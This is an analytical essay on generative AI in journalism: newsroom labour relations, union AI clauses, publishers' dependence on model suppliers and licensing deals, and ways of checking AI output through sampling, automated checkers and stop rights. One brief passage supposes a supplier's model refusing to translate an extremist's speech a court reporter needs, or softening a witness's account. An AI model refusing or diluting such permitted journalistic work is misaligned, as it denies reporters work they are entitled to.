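AI does change what managers need from reporters. An editor who wanted a second story used to need a reporter to write it, and the reporter could object, work slowly or negotiate. With the content scaling agent, the editor can produce the second story without asking the reporter. Reporters still have some leverage because the tool needs original reporting, but they have less say over what happens to that reporting after they file it. Human review makes the extra stories easier to defend because the company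 can tell readers that a person checked them.

The managers' best argument is that AI could give journalists more time for reporting. According to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP, reporters at *The Plain Dealer* gather the facts and AI drafts the stories, a system that editor Chris Quinn defends as the best use of limited resources. If drafting takes a reporter an hour a day and checking the AI's draft takes 20 minutes, the reporter gains more than three hours a week for interviews.

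Management decides whether reporters keep those hours, and could instead ask for more stories or employ fewer reporters. Before the layoffs, McClatchy defended its use of AI by saying it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. If AI was helping to pay for more reporting, the September cuts more than reversed the gain. Some McClatchy journalists also told Straight Arrow that they lost time fixing errors the tool introduced.

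### Should a contract fix the rules?

Few American journalists have the protection that Politico's union enforced. In February 2026, the NewsGuild's president told the Associated Press that 57 of the union's 283 contracts at American news organisations, or 20%, mentioned AI. The number has probably risen since, partly through agreements at McClatchy and the news site VTDigger. Most journalists have no union contract. A Pew Research Center survey found that about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*.

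Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 3% of American journalists had AI terms in a union contract in early 2026. This is only a rough guess because the figures are four years apart, the NewsGuild is not the only union, and larger newsrooms may be more likely to have such terms.

Some employers object to AI clauses on principle. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, refused its union's request for commitments on disclosure and human involvement, and about 150 union members went on strike for a day in April 2026. Its spokesman, Tyson Evans, told the Associated Press that it would be wrong to "freeze editorial decisions in a contract that will last years". He said the technology was changing too quickly for anyone to know what such promises would mean later. ProPublica offered larger severance payments if AI led to layoffs, which it considered unlikely.

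*The New York Times* took a similar position in its contract talks. Its editorial principles already forbid the newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but managers did not want that rule in a contract because they wanted to stay flexible.

ProPublica's argument is reasonable for detailed rules about particular uses. The union negotiators in Idaho ran into the problem when they tried to ban deepfakes, because careless wording could also have stopped the paper from showing a simulated flood. Even a rule that a person must review every item could become wasteful if a tool made fewer mistakes on some task than its reviewers did.

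The argument is much weaker against a duty to give notice and negotiate, because that duty requires no predictions about technology. Politico's contract did not have to name Report Builder to cover it. Flexibility also leaves journalists less protected, since a company can withdraw a policy that exists only on its website. Months before the *Miami Herald*'s AI policy disappeared from the site, Clark said of it, "they can change it anytime they like".

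Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, told Straight Arrow that unionising is a "blunt instrument" for deciding how to use new technology, and warned that a large company can respond harshly to it at a small paper. She and her colleagues recommend that newsrooms set up AI committees with people from different backgrounds. A committee could judge each tool on its merits and revise its decision as the tool improved, which is hard to do through a contract. But Politico's managers bypassed a binding contract until an arbitrator ruled against them, and a committee that can only give advice would be easier to ignore.

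## Power between news organisations and technology suppliers

McClatchy's managers decide how many stories the content scaling agent produces, but they don't control how its model, Claude, works. Anthropic trains, updates and prices Claude. Most newsrooms that generate text with AI also depend on a supplier, a company that provides the model, tool or computing they use. Managers may have very little power over the supplier even when they have a lot over their journalists.

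### Why newsrooms rent their models

For *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024), Felix Simon interviewed 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, as well as 36 outside experts, between July 2021 and September 2023. He found AI from Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost everywhere. Newsrooms used it to transcribe interviews, read scanned documents and label photographs, and publishers used it to personalise their websites.

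The interviewees mostly gave practical reasons for renting. Publishers lack the computing power and data to train a large model, and they can't match the salaries that technology companies pay. A British data manager did not mind depending on one company's technology if the price was right and competition worked. Others worried about lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes so expensive that the customer stays even when the terms get worse.

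Simon included no local news organisations, and he conducted most of the interviews before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. His evidence therefore applies more to transcription than to generated articles.

He expected publishers to start using suppliers' AI to produce news, and many now do. Some interviewees also feared that Google would answer people's questions itself and stop sending readers to news sites. Traffic from Google to news publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in The Straits Times' *Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode*. However, newsrooms can now choose among more suppliers, and some AI companies pay publishers for their journalism.

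### What the supplier decides

A newsroom that pays to use a supplier's model chooses the documents and writes the prompt it sends, but the supplier has already chosen the training data. A German data journalist told Simon that when Google's software analysed images, there was no way to know what data it had been trained on or what biases it had, even though the results could influence the story.

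Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and to prefer certain ways of writing. A model might refuse to translate an extremist's speech that a court reporter needs to quote, or soften a witness's description of violence. A better prompt sometimes helps, but the newsroom can't see or change the training that caused the problem.

The supplier also sets the price and decides when to replace a model. Business customers can often stay on an older version until the supplier retires it.

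Suppliers sometimes withdraw a service entirely. Graphiq, an American company, supplied the Associated Press, the *Los Angeles Times* and other newsrooms with interactive data graphics. Amazon bought it in 2017 and stopped offering the service to newsrooms. A journalist who remembered this told Simon that the newsrooms' effort had been "a total waste of time". *FAccT-Checked* describes such dependence as a shift of decision-making power from newsrooms to platforms and suppliers.

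### An update reaches the newsroom

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes 50 AI summaries a day, five days a week, and five editors check ten each. The supplier then replaces the model with one that writes more smoothly but drops attributions in 6% of summaries, up from 2%. For example, "police say the driver was drunk" becomes "the driver was drunk".

The newspaper's software would probably not detect the change, because the summaries would still arrive on time and have the right length. Each editor checks 50 summaries a week and would see, on average, one faulty summary before the update and three after it. With the old model, an editor would have seen three or more in about one week out of 13 by chance, so a single bad week would not be a reason to suspect the model.

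A shared record of corrections would show the change more clearly, with missing attributions across all five editors rising from about five a week to 15. But this works only if the editors notice the omissions and record their corrections. An editor who restores "police say" without recording it protects that story's readers but gives colleagues no sign that the tool has changed.

The newspaper could catch the fault before publication by keeping 500 old articles with their attributions marked and having both versions of the model summarise them. It would find about ten missing attributions with the old version and 30 with the new one. It would need advance notice of the update and access to both versions to run this test in time. Without notice, it would have to repeat the test regularly, and it would still find only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to check for. Simon's study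 describes manual testing of suppliers' systems as laborious.

Once the newspaper knows about the problem, it can change the prompt, return to the old version while that is still available, try another supplier, or tell its editors to check every attribution. It can't repair the model, and the supplier doesn't have to unless the contract covers such faults.

### Suppliers that are also customers and opponents

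In a licensing deal, the AI company pays the publisher for permission to use its journalism, so the two companies can be each other's customers. Sometimes they are also opponents in court. Lewis and colleagues point out that in early 2025 *The New York Times* allowed its staff to use OpenAI's technology with special approval while it was suing OpenAI for billions of dollars.

Many publishers work with one AI company while in dispute with another. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta but is suing the browser company Brave, which it accuses of selling News Corp content to AI companies. CNN licenses its journalism to Google and is suing Perplexity, an AI search company. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with it.

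Most terms of these deals are secret, though a few of the sums are known. Meta is paying News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. CNN and Google announced their agreement in October 2026 without disclosing the price, the products involved or whether Google may train models on CNN's journalism, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. Whether a deal covers training or only inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer a question, matters because a company permanently keeps what it gains from training on an archive, but needs continued access to the publisher's work to use current news in its answers.

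Lewis and colleagues argue that these deals formalise an unequal relationship, because publishers become providers of raw material and still need AI companies to reach their audiences. That seems too pessimistic about some agreements. Piers North, chief executive of the British publisher Reach, says his company's deal with Google lets it see how AI products use its content. The deal runs for two years, according to Digiday's *Reach CEO touts Google AI deal as a template*, so Reach will have a chance to renegotiate. Reach has also sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter.

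But the published terms of these deals cover what AI companies may do with journalism. They give editors no say over how a rented model writes, when it changes or what it refuses to do.

### Who gains from the editors' work?

AI suppliers get some of the benefit of human review while keeping control of their models. Editors turn unreliable output into something a newspaper can publish, and the newspaper puts its name on the result. If a false accusation gets through, the person it harms will usually find it easier to sue the newspaper than the supplier.

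The newsroom also pays most of the cost of quality control. In a hypothetical example, a summary costs one cent in supplier fees, and an editor who costs $30 an hour takes two minutes to check it. The check costs a dollar, a hundred times the fee. If an update makes the summaries worse and each check takes three minutes, the newsroom pays another 50 cents per summary while the supplier still collects one cent. *The GenAI Catch-22* cites several researchers who expect generative AI to increase the need for quality assurance.

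Newspapers have long bought text from news agencies. An agency employs reporters who can answer questions about a story, and it sends all its customers a correction when it gets something wrong. But when a newspaper finds a false sentence in an AI summary, other papers that use the same model are usually not told, and may have to discover the same weakness themselves.

Simon writes that publishers' use of AI "at times" helps improve technology companies' systems. Critics sometimes say that editors train the supplier's models for free, but whether their corrections are used this way depends on the contract and on how the tool works. If an editor fixes a summary in the newspaper's own publishing system, the supplier may never receive the correction. The terms may also differ between a company account and the private chatbot account that a reporter uses at work. An AI company's crawler (a program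 that copies web pages) may still collect the corrected article from the public web.

The argument is right about who pays and who answers for mistakes, but it overstates how much suppliers' power depends on human review. That power comes mainly from their computing, their data and, in Google's case, its audience. If newspapers stopped checking AI text, suppliers would still set the prices and readers would see more errors. Review makes it easier for a newsroom to keep buying a flawed product, but it can also help the newsroom leave a supplier, because a good record of corrections shows which supplier's model causes the most work.

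In *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI* (2022), Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues treat the media as responsible for how they use AI, but ask whether the media can exercise that responsibility. A newspaper that can test a model and switch to another is much better able to do so than one that can only correct the model's output.

### Large publishers, local papers and smaller languages

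Large publishers have the most options. *The New York Times* has built its own summarising tool, Echo, and can afford a long lawsuit. According to *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), small organisations may adopt AI to survive, even if they have to give up some editorial control and accept weak bargaining power.

Sites with small daily audiences have also lost more of their search traffic: 60% over two years, compared with 22% for larger sites, according to Chartbeat figures in TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*. AI answers are not the only cause. A local paper that has lost readers and revenue will find it harder to pay for a developer or a lawyer, but local publishers can share the cost of a lawsuit. More than 30 of them, with about 400 titles in total, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, Tobitt reports.

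AI models may suit newsrooms in poorer countries less well. Lewis and colleagues point out that suppliers train the models mostly on English-language data and Western cultural norms. Google and Meta fund AI training for journalists in Africa, Latin America and Asia, which helps newsrooms with basic infrastructure but also ties them to the companies' products.

Working in a smaller language can put news organisations at a disadvantage in rich countries too. *Public service media, responsible AI and user needs* (Brin, 2025) notes concerns about data quality in small news markets, especially for languages with little digital material. If a tool hypothetically made three times as many mistakes in Lithuanian as in English, a Lithuanian editor would have to make three times as many corrections to publish summaries of the same quality. The research behind Brin's point dates from 2023, and newer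 models are better in many languages.

A publisher's size within its country also seems to matter. OpenAI has signed deals with India's two largest newspaper groups, reportedly worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Both sums are small next to News Corp's, although the buyers differ and the rights may too. A small paper in Assam or Kerala would probably find it much harder to get OpenAI to negotiate.

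### Summaries and headlines that no newsroom editor approves

Newsrooms can check the AI text they publish themselves, but not the summaries a platform writes. Google's AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google also appears to have begun grouping related stories from several publishers under one prominent AI summary in Discover, its feed of recommended articles.

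Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* describes how Google rewrites publishers' headlines. Suppose a newspaper writes "Shopkeeper charged with fraud" and a platform changes it to "Shopkeeper's fraud exposed". The editor approved the article but never saw the new headline, yet readers may still blame the newspaper if its name appears underneath.

A licensing deal doesn't necessarily change this. Google's News AI program, which now includes more than 400 publications, began by testing AI summaries and audio briefings in Google News. Publishers receive money, attribution and links, but CNN's agreement gives it no control over Google's broader search results, according to TheWrap. The Munich ruling may help people defamed by an AI Overview, but it gives publishers no right to approve summaries in advance.

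Publishers have taken complaints about Google's AI summaries to regulators and courts, with mixed results. In August 2026 a group representing French daily newspapers told the country's competition authority that the summaries breached agreements from 2022. On 1 October an American judge dismissed a lawsuit over the summaries by the publisher Penske Media, though Penske may file it again. The British competition authority has drawn up new obligations for Google, according to *İngiltere’den yapay zeka özetlerine kıskaç*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. Two weeks after the Penske ruling, Google said it would make links in its AI results more prominent. That may bring some readers back to the original article, but it doesn't correct a bad summary for those who stay on Google.

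### How newsrooms can regain some choice

Competition gives newsrooms an alternative if a supplier raises its price or withdraws a model. The four models in Yu and colleagues' test of generated versions scored within about ten percentage points of one another. A newsroom could probably switch between them without a large loss of quality on that task, although it would have to adapt its prompts and software and test everything again. Switching would not eliminate omissions, because even the best model left out about a fifth of the important content.

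A newsroom can also download a publicly released model and run it on its own computers. The developer can't change or withdraw that copy, so the newspaper with the missing attributions would never have received the update. The newsroom still inherits the developer's training data and built-in preferences, and has to pay for hardware and maintenance staff. One such model, Qwen3-32B, scored lowest in Yu and colleagues' test. Lewis and colleagues say that cheaper models such as DeepSeek have made AI more affordable for small newsrooms. In Chile, engineers and researchers began building Latam-GPT, which is meant to reflect Latin American languages and cultures better than imported models do, but building such a model takes a lot of data, computing power and expertise.

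The EU's AI Act may discourage newsrooms from adapting AI systems to their own needs and make buying a finished product look safer. Natali Helberger, whom Lewis and colleagues quote, warns that a newsroom that adapts a system could count as its provider under the Act and take on many more legal duties.

Public broadcasters have shared some of the costs. Those in Ireland, Sweden, Germany, Lithuania and Portugal use PEACH, a personalisation system from the European Broadcasting Union. The Swiss broadcaster RTS developed BakerStreet, an application that transcribes, translates and summarises material, and shares its prompt library across its parent organisation, SRG. A journalist wrote and approved the prompt for its article summaries, so the newsroom controls the instructions even if the model comes from outside. This description comes from an interview with BakerStreet's product manager, quoted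 by Brin, not from an independent evaluation. The tool needs a team of seven, which is the number of reporters the *Centre Daily Times* had when they unionised.

Publishers can also negotiate together. More than 80 organisations in over 20 countries have joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which wants common standards for AI licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). It is too early to tell whether SPUR will get its members better terms. Large platforms can also refuse a deal. When Australia and Canada tried to make them share revenue with news organisations, some removed news from their products or made uneven deals that favoured publishers with more bargaining power.

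The best evidence that joint pressure from publishers can work comes from a dispute with Meta in October 2026. Meta planned new commercial terms for businesses with accounts on its platforms, and publishers feared the terms would let it take material from their websites without permission or payment. The News/Media Alliance (2026), an American trade group, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". Meta replied that it was not changing how it collected web pages and that sites could still signal their preferences to its crawlers. It removed the word "train" from the terms on 16 October, but publishers' associations around the world still sent letters of protest on 22 October. Meta then postponed the terms by three weeks, according to Digiday's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*.

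On 5 November Meta indefinitely delayed its updated business and ad terms, as Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The publishers had stopped a change that few of them could have stopped alone, but they had not improved their existing position. Meta's current advertising terms already allow it to crawl advertisers' websites, including for AI training, as Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

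## Arrangements other than one person approving every item

A newsroom can rarely change the model it rents, but it can change how people and software check the output. Most publishers have a person approve each item. Agnes Stenbom Swedling, in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, argues that responsible AI does not always require a human in the loop, and that newsrooms should first ask what people do best. She founded a foresight lab at Schibsted, VG's owner, and is writing a doctorate on AI in journalism.

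Her practical argument is that oversight can't keep up as systems grow more complex, and that nobody can approve text that a system composes for one reader at the moment of reading. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks news production could move in that direction, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026*. Stenbom Swedling adds that reviewers who can't keep up become moral crumple zones, and that a job that consists mainly of bearing responsibility wastes most of a journalist's abilities.

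She imagines two ways to cover corporate earnings with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In the "machine-centric" newsroom, agents fetch the filings, write articles and distribute them instantly, and journalists are there mostly to take the blame. In the "human-centric" newsroom, agents still write the basic reports but also flag unusual patterns, while reporters decide what matters and interview people.

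The human-centric newsroom offers the better job, but she doesn't explain who checks its basic reports. If an agent gets a profit figure wrong, a reporter doing an interview about another company won't correct it. Editors can't approve a language model's rules in advance, as they could with the Associated Press's templates, so the newsroom needs some other check. She also gives no data to support her claim that the industry is drifting towards the machine-centric model.

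In interviews for the Reuters Institute covering 13 countries, Ramaa Sharma found some newsrooms with no AI policy, some that rely on guidelines and a human in the loop, and a few with specialist staff. Czech Television, for instance, appointed an intellectual property lawyer as its first responsible AI officer in January 2026. But specialists can't do all the work alone. Annika Ruoranen, who used to do this job at YLE, said she had to ask middle managers who were already "super packed" to take on AI governance too. At the Indian news site Scroll, checking AI text tired staff so much that the site limited how much of it they are expected to review.

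Sharma concludes that newsrooms should build controls into their systems rather than rely on people to catch every error. A journalist can forget or ignore a written guideline, as happened at *Berlingske*, but a publishing system can block an item that fails a check. Her interviews show that some newsrooms are moving towards such controls, but not whether they publish fewer errors as a result.

### A second model and simpler checks

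At VG, one AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the paper's roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Trattner reports that in October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. A journalist then checks the suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

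It is hard to judge the second model by its rejection rate, because a perfect checker and one that chose at random could both reject one in six suggestions. To measure its accuracy, people would have to grade a batch of suggestions without knowing its verdicts, then count the bad ones it accepted and the good ones it rejected.

Using a second model to check copy saves journalists from reading some bad copy, and costs little more than one extra request per item. But the two models may share weaknesses, especially if they come from the same supplier. Omissions are also difficult for software to spot, and were the only errors that every AI checker missed in Litvak's test. The people who check after the model may also read less carefully, as can happen with a second human reader.

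Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in Røros, Norway, uses a simpler automatic check. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), written with a colleague, its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, describes asking a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The newspaper reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer.

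Ordinary code could do this more reliably. It would search the source for the exact words of each quotation and block the item if they were missing. Fjell-Ljom prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules can do the job. Such a check would have caught the invented quotations at Ars Technica if it had access to Scott Shambaugh's blog. It would not detect a genuine quotation that the article attributed to the wrong person or cut misleadingly.

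### Links from claims to sources

Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI product development at Scroll, has been introducing a system called the News Atom. It labels each sentence of a story with its origin, attribution and editorial context. If those labels stayed attached when AI shortened the story, software could flag a sentence that had lost an attribution such as "police say".

Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a related idea that *The New York Times* presented at a conference. The presenters limit what a tool can display so that an unsupported claim can't appear as a verified one. For example, a tool might show a sentence as fact only if it could attach a passage from a document.

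Links help editors find evidence faster, but the linked source may not support the claim. When the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested public AI assistants on news questions in 2025, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, most commonly with sourcing. According to Vice, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. In the part of the test that was comparable with an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. These were consumer chatbots, and newer models have replaced them, so the percentages don't apply to a newsroom tool that works from a single document. The results are still a reason for editors to open a link before trusting it.

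Editors may not check the citations. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," Veronika Macurova Krizova, Czech Television's responsible AI officer, told Sharma. A publishing system could require editors to click every link, but it couldn't make them read the source. Somebody also has to label the original stories, or check the labels if software creates them.

### Tests before and after a tool goes live

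A newsroom can also test a tool for faults before using it on real stories. Rafael Patron, who heads a committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, calls a test before purchase a snapshot in *KI i redaksjonen* (2026). He imagines a local paper whose summarising tool passes its tests. Three months later, the tool produces a summary that reports a man "was convicted" but omits that he has appealed and the judgment is not final.

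Besides correcting the sentence, the newsroom should, in his view, find out whether the tool has made the same mistake in other stories, tell the editors on duty what to check by hand, and add the example to the tool's test set so that the next version has to get it right. He also recommends a register that lists each use of AI, the person responsible for it, the material the tool may access and the human check before publication. It should list uses rather than products, because the same model may be harmless for suggesting headlines but risky for summarising a court judgment.

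A clean test result can be less reassuring than it looks. If a tool gets a proportion *p* of articles wrong, its chance of passing *n* test articles without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tool that gets 3% of articles wrong has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test articles without an error. If it makes errors only in court stories and the test set includes three of them, the chance is much higher. A newsroom should therefore include in its test set many more stories in which a mistake would do serious harm than it publishes on an ordinary day.

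Preparing such tests takes time that a small paper may not have. Fjell-Ljom has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, but its editors admit that they have not yet built repeatable tests. Because they run their model on their own computer, an old test result at least stays valid for longer. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot's supplier and runs its own evaluation every two weeks, according to Sharma.

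Newsrooms can use the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) to decide what to test for. It lists common kinds of failure, including invented facts, outdated information, events in the wrong order and false claims about causes.

### A thousand versions a day

Suppose a publisher's tool generates 1,000 story versions a day, and ten of them (1%) contain an error. Checking a version takes four minutes, the slow end of the *Bergens Tidende* estimates, and people notice 80% of the errors in what they read. The publisher could have people read everything, read a random 5% after publication, or read only what an automatic checker flags. The checker flags 80% of the faulty versions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. All these figures are invented, and the results are daily averages.

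| Arrangement | Versions people read | Reading time | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000 | 66 h 40 min | 8 | 2 |
| People read a random 5% | 50 | 3 h 20 min | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| People read flagged versions | 107 | 7 h 8 min | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Reading everything corrects the most errors but would keep more than eight people busy for a full working day. The 80% catch rate is probably too high for someone who reads 120 versions a day and finds a mistake in about one of them.

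The random sample corrects almost nothing. The chance that it includes at least one faulty version is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or about 40%. On three days out of five, the reviewers would find nothing wrong even if they read perfectly, while ten faulty versions were online. When they did find an error, some readers would already have seen it.

Sampling is more useful for measuring a tool's performance. The 350 versions sampled in a week have a 97% chance of including at least one faulty one. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the first day's sample would have a 92% chance of including an error. Sampling can also reveal patterns across many texts. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that 10,000 translations can show whether a tool uses male pronouns too often, while a single one can't. Software could count the pronouns in all of them, so this kind of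 check needn't be limited to a sample.

Reading only the flagged versions corrects 80% as many errors as reading everything, in about a ninth of the time. That result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the checker. Even with the checker assumed here, reviewers would read about 12 sound versions for every faulty one and might start to ignore the flags. If the checker flagged one version in six, as often as the second model at VG rejected suggestions, reading the flagged versions would take about 11 hours.

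Nobody would read the other 893 versions before publication. Automated checks alone don't count as human review in the EU, so those versions could need labels there. A publisher could combine the two methods by also sampling 50 of the unflagged versions each day. Each day's sample would have only an 11% chance of including either of the two faulty versions that the checker missed, but over several months the samples would give the publisher examples of what the checker overlooks.

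### Limits on what AI may do

The publisher could also generate fewer versions, or keep AI away from stories in which an error would hurt somebody. This prevents some errors, but the publisher loses the output or the time that AI would have provided. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that the BBC uses AI for specific, low-risk tasks, and that *The Guardian* limits it to support work such as transcription, document analysis and image descriptions. The study is based on public documents such as policies and trial reports, which may differ from what staff do in practice.

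InPublishing reports that Mediahuis, which publishes about 25 titles in five European countries, allows AI-generated content only in "first line" news, the routine reporting of events. The company is testing how much of this work it can automate. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes a chain of agents that choose stories from a database of sources, such as parliaments, news agencies and politicians' social media posts, and that then write the text, find pictures and check for legal and factual problems. A person reviews the result and publishes it.

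Mediahuis wants its 2,000 journalists to have more time for interviews and original reporting, which fits Stenbom Swedling's advice to build the work around what people do best. But for routine stories, software decides what has "public value" and a person sees only the finished story, much as in the machine-centric newsroom she describes. Limiting AI to routine stories may also let in risky ones, since a politician's post can be routine news and still contain a false accusation. A rule against using AI for allegations against identifiable people would be narrower and probably safer.

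### The right to stop a tool

In December 2025 *The Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn its reporting into audio. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that more than two-thirds of the scripts had failed to meet the paper's standards in internal tests. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* puts the failure rate at between 68% and 84% over three rounds. The *Post* had told testers to fail any script they had doubts about, so the figures probably overstate how many scripts had serious errors.

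After the launch, some on the product team saw the errors as a normal part of releasing a feature still in testing, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. An editor disagreed, saying, "If we were serious, we would pull this tool immediately," as quoted in Futurism's *Told You So*. Management kept the podcast, noting that it was labeled "beta".

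The tests found the problem, but the tool launched anyway. A right to stop would give a named person in the newsroom, such as the editor on duty, the authority to switch off a tool without the product department's permission. The right would be easier to use if everyone agreed beforehand on what would trigger it.

For the service with 1,000 versions a day, the trigger could be three or more errors in the daily sample of 50. If reviewers notice every error in the sample, the service would reach the trigger on 1.4% of days at its usual 1% error rate, or about five days a year. At a 5% error rate, it would reach the trigger on 46% of days, with an 84% chance of doing so within three days. A lower trigger would detect the rise in errors sooner but would also stop the service more often when its error rate is normal.

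Like the power to reject a draft, the right to stop a tool provides causal power but not the other three conditions that Sterz and colleagues identify for effective oversight.

### Consultation without a say

The *Post*'s testers took part in developing the podcast and gave clear verdicts, but they had no power over its launch. Staff at the Associated Press have complained of being similarly removed from decisions. In an internal discussion, a product manager for AI wrote that "resistance is futile", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026). One reporter replied that the people guiding AI decisions seemed to live in a different reality from those who do the reporting. The AP said the discussion did not represent its overall position on AI.

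Journalists have more influence when they help shape a tool. Djinn, which searches public documents for possible stories, learns news judgment from journalists who rate its output thumbs up or down. One of its presenters said it had cut their daily search from two hours to ten minutes, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025*. For a *Toronto Star* investigation into the powers of Ontario's mayors, journalists first wrote down their editorial criteria, and a custom AI tool applied them to thousands of documents. The Online Journalism Blog's *Many newsrooms are not optimised for what humans do best* contrasts this approach with the "reverse centaur", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for a person conscripted to assist a machine.

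VG's Buddy Reader suggests improvements to nearly finished stories and lets journalists choose what kind of help they want. VG (2026) says in an article on OpenAI's website that about half the newsroom uses it in a typical week. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that journalists can choose not to use the tool. Journalists who can ignore a tool have some power over it, because its developers have to make it useful.

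Journalists can change which stories Djinn finds by rating its suggestions, but this gives them no say in whether their newspaper uses Djinn or what managers do with the time it saves. Managers can also find new uses for AI during a dispute. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi report that when *Guardian* journalists went on strike in December 2024, management allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write image descriptions. The journalists' union called this an attempt to undermine collective bargaining, but management disputes the details.

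Journalists have a real say, rather than just being consulted, if their answer could change the decision. At Politico it eventually could, because the contract required management to negotiate and an arbitrator enforced it. But if journalists had a veto, they might block a translation tool that threatened their jobs even if it gave thousands of people news in a language they could read. David Caswell, an adviser to newsrooms whom Stenbom Swedling quotes, thinks the industry already puts the importance of journalists above the needs of the public.

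### Procedure in place of a person

Suppose one of the 1,000 versions falsely calls a man a convicted thief. The tool had passed its tests, the checker did not flag the version, and it was not in the sample. Everyone followed the procedure, and the newspaper published the accusation without anyone deciding to publish it. The publisher may still be liable, but the man could reasonably complain that nobody at the newspaper had considered the accusation before publishing it.

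Patron's register partly solves this problem by assigning editorial responsibility to a named person in charge of each use of AI. That person can answer for choosing the tool, for the number of errors the newsroom tolerates, and for failing to act if the samples get worse. This is fairer than blaming an editor who had to approve 80 summaries in a day, because the named person has more control over the causes of the error. But it works only if that person can also change or stop the tool. Otherwise, they would be blamed for errors they couldn't prevent.

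It does not fully answer the man's complaint. Vold and her colleague write in their article about Fjell-Ljom that a newsroom must decide which errors are acceptable in its journalism. An editor can defend a small rate of clumsy headlines or wrong opening hours that way, but could hardly tell the man that his case was an acceptable error. Someone should still read every version that accuses an identifiable person of wrongdoing, and a newsroom without time for this can leave those stories out of the service.
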